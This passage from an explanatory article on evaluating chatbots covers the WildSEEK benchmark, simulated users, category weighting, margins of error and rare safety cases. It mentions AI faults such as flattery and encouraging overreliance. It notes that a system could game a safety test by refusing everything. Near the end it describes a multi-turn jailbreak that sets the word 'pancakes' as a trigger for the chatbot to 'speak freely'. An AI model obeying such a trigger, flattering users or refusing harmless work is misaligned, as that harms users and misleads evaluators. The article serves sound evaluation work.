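*WildSEEK* takes its cases from stored conversations instead. It contains 3,077 hand-labelled information-seeking messages from WildChat, ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a smaller set of prompts that about a thousand survey respondents donated. Each message is labelled with a domain, such as health or politics, and as either *factoid*, if a single verifiable source could answer it, or *analytical*, if the answer needs interpretation or judgement. For example, "Foods high in protein" is factoid, and a question about how to study when mentally drained after work is analytical.

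The researchers trained classifiers on the hand labels, then ran the classifiers on more than 1.8 million messages. Over a third of the information-seeking messages fell in domains where a bad answer could do serious harm. About 60% were analytical, so a test of only factual questions would miss most of what these people wanted to know.

The distinction also determines how to score the answers. Fact-checking software can assess a factoid answer, but it can't settle whether a divorced parent should move abroad. *WildSEEK* fact-checks only the answers to factoid messages, and has a language model judge both kinds of answer for faults such as flattery, encouraging people to rely on the AI too much, assuming the user is American, and handling vulnerable people badly. Those four were the most common faults in the three systems it tested, and most of them were more frequent in answers to analytical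 questions. Letting the systems search the web didn't consistently help.

A wrong answer to a factoid question can still do serious harm. Another factoid example asks whether someone allergic to one antibiotic can take a different one. A wrong answer could kill that person, while a poor answer about studying when tired would probably only waste an evening. A taxonomy therefore needs to keep domain and question type as separate dimensions, and within health a team would want another for urgency.

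Test cases need their context as much as messages being labelled do. One example asks the chatbot to estimate the effect of inflation "in this scenario", which it can't do without knowing the scenario.

### Simulated users

A fixed list of messages can't test a system on a long task, because what a person says next depends on what the system has just done. Hiring people for every test is expensive, which is one reason developers use language models as simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well simulated users stand in for real people, using sessions of people working with AI agents on things like web apps, games and designs.

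One of their measures is a small taxonomy at work. A language model sorts each user message into one of ten actions, such as asking for a change, reporting a fault, adding a task or telling the agent to go on. The researchers leave out the opening request, which the simulated user copies from the real one. For each action they take the smaller of the two shares, real or simulated, and add these up. Here is an invented example with three actions:

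| Action | Real users | Simulated users | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Report a fault | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Tell the agent to go on | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The score is 70 out of 100. It would be 100 if the two mixes were identical.

A good match with real users doesn't prove that simulated users are realistic. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made some simulated users worse to see whether the match score would fall. When they cut sessions short, the score went up. Their normal simulated users talked for longer than real people, so stopping early brought session length and the mix of actions closer to those of real sessions, even though the simulated users now left before checking the work.

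Something similar happened when they told simulated users to approve broken work. If every user did this, the change showed in the mix of actions. But when only a quarter of the sessions had such users, the altered set usually looked more realistic than the original, which got the higher score in only 14% of comparisons. One possible reason is that the normal simulated users complained too much, and the users who approved broken work balanced them out.

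People also struggled to spot the faults. When they compared a normal session with a spoiled one, they identified the spoiled one 56% of the time (counting "unsure" as half right), little better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues therefore score simulated users on whether they rank agents in the same order as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it imitates. The mix of actions is one of four parts of the group score. They tried six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three of the simulators are versions of their own method, which gives a language model a profile of the real user.

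| Simulator | Ranking agents | Behaviour as a group | Matching the individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own method, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Own method, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Own method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The simulator with the most realistic group behaviour wasn't the best at ranking agents. Of the 36 possible pairs of nine agents, SimulatorArena's users put about 30 in the right order and the Sonnet 5 users about 26. SimulatorArena might be a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to know which agent is better, but perhaps not for someone studying how people react to mistakes. The "right" order comes from a language model's reading of real users' reactions, not from a direct measure of quality. The same model also read the simulated users'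 reactions, so the rankings from real and simulated users could share its mistakes.

One of the printed sessions shows why ranking is hard. The simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another gave only instructions for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both "perfect".

### How weights choose the winner

After scoring systems in each category, a team usually wants to know which is best overall. Suppose it tests two systems in three categories and records the percentage of cases each gets right.

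| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Total with shares of 60, 30 and 10% | Total with shares of 70, 25 and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| System B | 85 | 82 | 70 | 82.6 | 83.5 |

The totals weight each category by its share of use. For A, the first total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 82.0. B scores higher with the first set of shares and A scores higher with the second, although neither system has changed. If category 2 stays at 30%, the two systems tie when category 3 makes up about 8% of use. Labelling errors alone could change a small category's share enough to reverse the ranking, and so could counting messages instead of people.

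If a team averages all its test cases equally, each category is still implicitly weighted by its share of the cases. That share may only reflect how easy the cases were to collect.

### How many cases each category needs

A test of 500 cases in the first set of proportions would have 300 in category 1, 150 in category 2 and only 50 in category 3. If A gets 20 of those 50 right, its score is 40%, but another 50 cases of the same kind could easily give a different result. The usual margin of error is

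1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share correct and n is the number of cases. For A this gives 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.136, or about 14 percentage points either way. Its true score in category 3 could plausibly be anything from 26% to 54%.

That alone moves A's total by about 1.4 points in either direction, more than twice B's lead of 0.6. The uncertainty in the other two categories brings the possible error in A's total to about 3 points. An honest evaluator would call the two systems tied overall, but could still say with some confidence that B is better in category 3, because a 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance even with 50 cases.

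Without testing more cases, the team can reduce the margin of error for A in category 3 from 14 points to about 7 by dividing the 500 cases equally, with about 167 in each category. It can still weight the categories by usage when it calculates the total, whose margin rises only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.4 points. It is usually a mistake to let usage decide both the number of cases in a category and its weight.

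Small categories are common. Wang and colleagues list MT Bench, an earlier benchmark, as having 80 questions across eight tasks, an average of ten per task. If each question were marked right or wrong, a score of 40% on ten questions would have a margin of error of about 30 points. A team would need about 370 cases in category 3 to reduce the margin to 5 points.

### Weighting by use, by severity, or not at all

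Weighting categories by their share of use makes sense when the goal is to estimate how many requests will go well and failures are about equally harmful in every category. A company choosing a default system for drafting, editing and summarizing office documents could reasonably do this. It should base the shares on the people who will use the system, including those who gave up on the current product, not on a public collection of requests.

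When some failures do much more harm than others, the weights should include severity. Suppose people make 1,000 requests with the second set of shares, so that 700 are in category 1, 250 in category 2 and 50 in category 3. A fails on 70, 50 and 30 of them, or 150 in all. B fails on 105, 45 and 15, or 165 in all. If every failure is equally bad, A is better. But if a failure in category 3 does ten times as much harm as any other, B is better, because A's failures do 420 units of harm and B's do 300.

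Severity weights don't always have to be exact to be useful, though the main objection to them is that nobody can say a failure is exactly ten times as bad. In this example, B comes out ahead whenever a failure in category 3 is more than twice as bad as a failure in the other two. If category 3 is medical advice and the others are editing and trivia, most people would accept that, whether they put the number at 10 or 50. When the winner depends on whether the number is 10 or 12, the team should say that severity doesn't settle which system is better.

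Sometimes it is better not to combine category scores into a total, partly because good results in one category may not make up for bad ones in another. For example, translating well shouldn't offset encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves. In such cases, a minimum score for each critical category works better than any weighting, and a system that misses a minimum fails regardless of its other scores.

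Readers may also have different uses in mind. A law firm and a game studio would weight the same categories very differently, so they are better off with separate scores and the number of cases behind each than with a total. Similar overall scores can also hide differences between simulators. Luna and τ²-bench score 61 and 59 overall, but Luna's simulated users are better at matching individuals, while τ²-bench's are better at behaving like a real group. Zhou and colleagues print the three separate scores beside the total because a total can conceal different failures.

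A total score is also misleading if different plausible weights produce different winners, as they do for systems A and B. The team can publish the category scores and say which shares favour each system.

### Why a safety test needs rare requests

A random sample of conversations contains mostly ordinary requests, so it can miss serious dangers. The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 47% chance of containing no such case. A sample of 10,000 would contain about eight, too few to compare two systems.

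Whole subjects can be nearly as rare. In the logs behind *WildSEEK*, neither politics nor law accounts for much more than 2.3% of information-seeking messages. In the hand-labelled set, politics makes up 6% and law 8%, and 96% of the messages belong to one of six risky domains. That concentration makes the set far more useful for testing safety than a random sample of the same size, but it also means that its overall failure rate doesn't estimate how often a system fails in normal use. To estimate that, a team would have to weight each domain by its share in the logs and add cases from outside the risky domains.

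A team can find additional rare cases by running a classifier over a large log, though this finds only requests the classifier recognizes. Incident reports and specialists such as doctors or fraud investigators can supply others. The team also has to write some cases from scratch, because an attack may not have happened yet. An attack missing from last month's log can still become common, since someone who finds a trick that works can repeat it thousands of times.

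Some of these tricks need more than one message. Shelby and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot that the word "pancakes" means it should speak freely, and then includes the word in a later request. If a test contained only the later message, the chatbot would refuse it and the testers would miss the problem.

Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a system refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million such requests a year would produce 10,000 harmful answers.

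The test also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions about how a piece of malware worked. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything.
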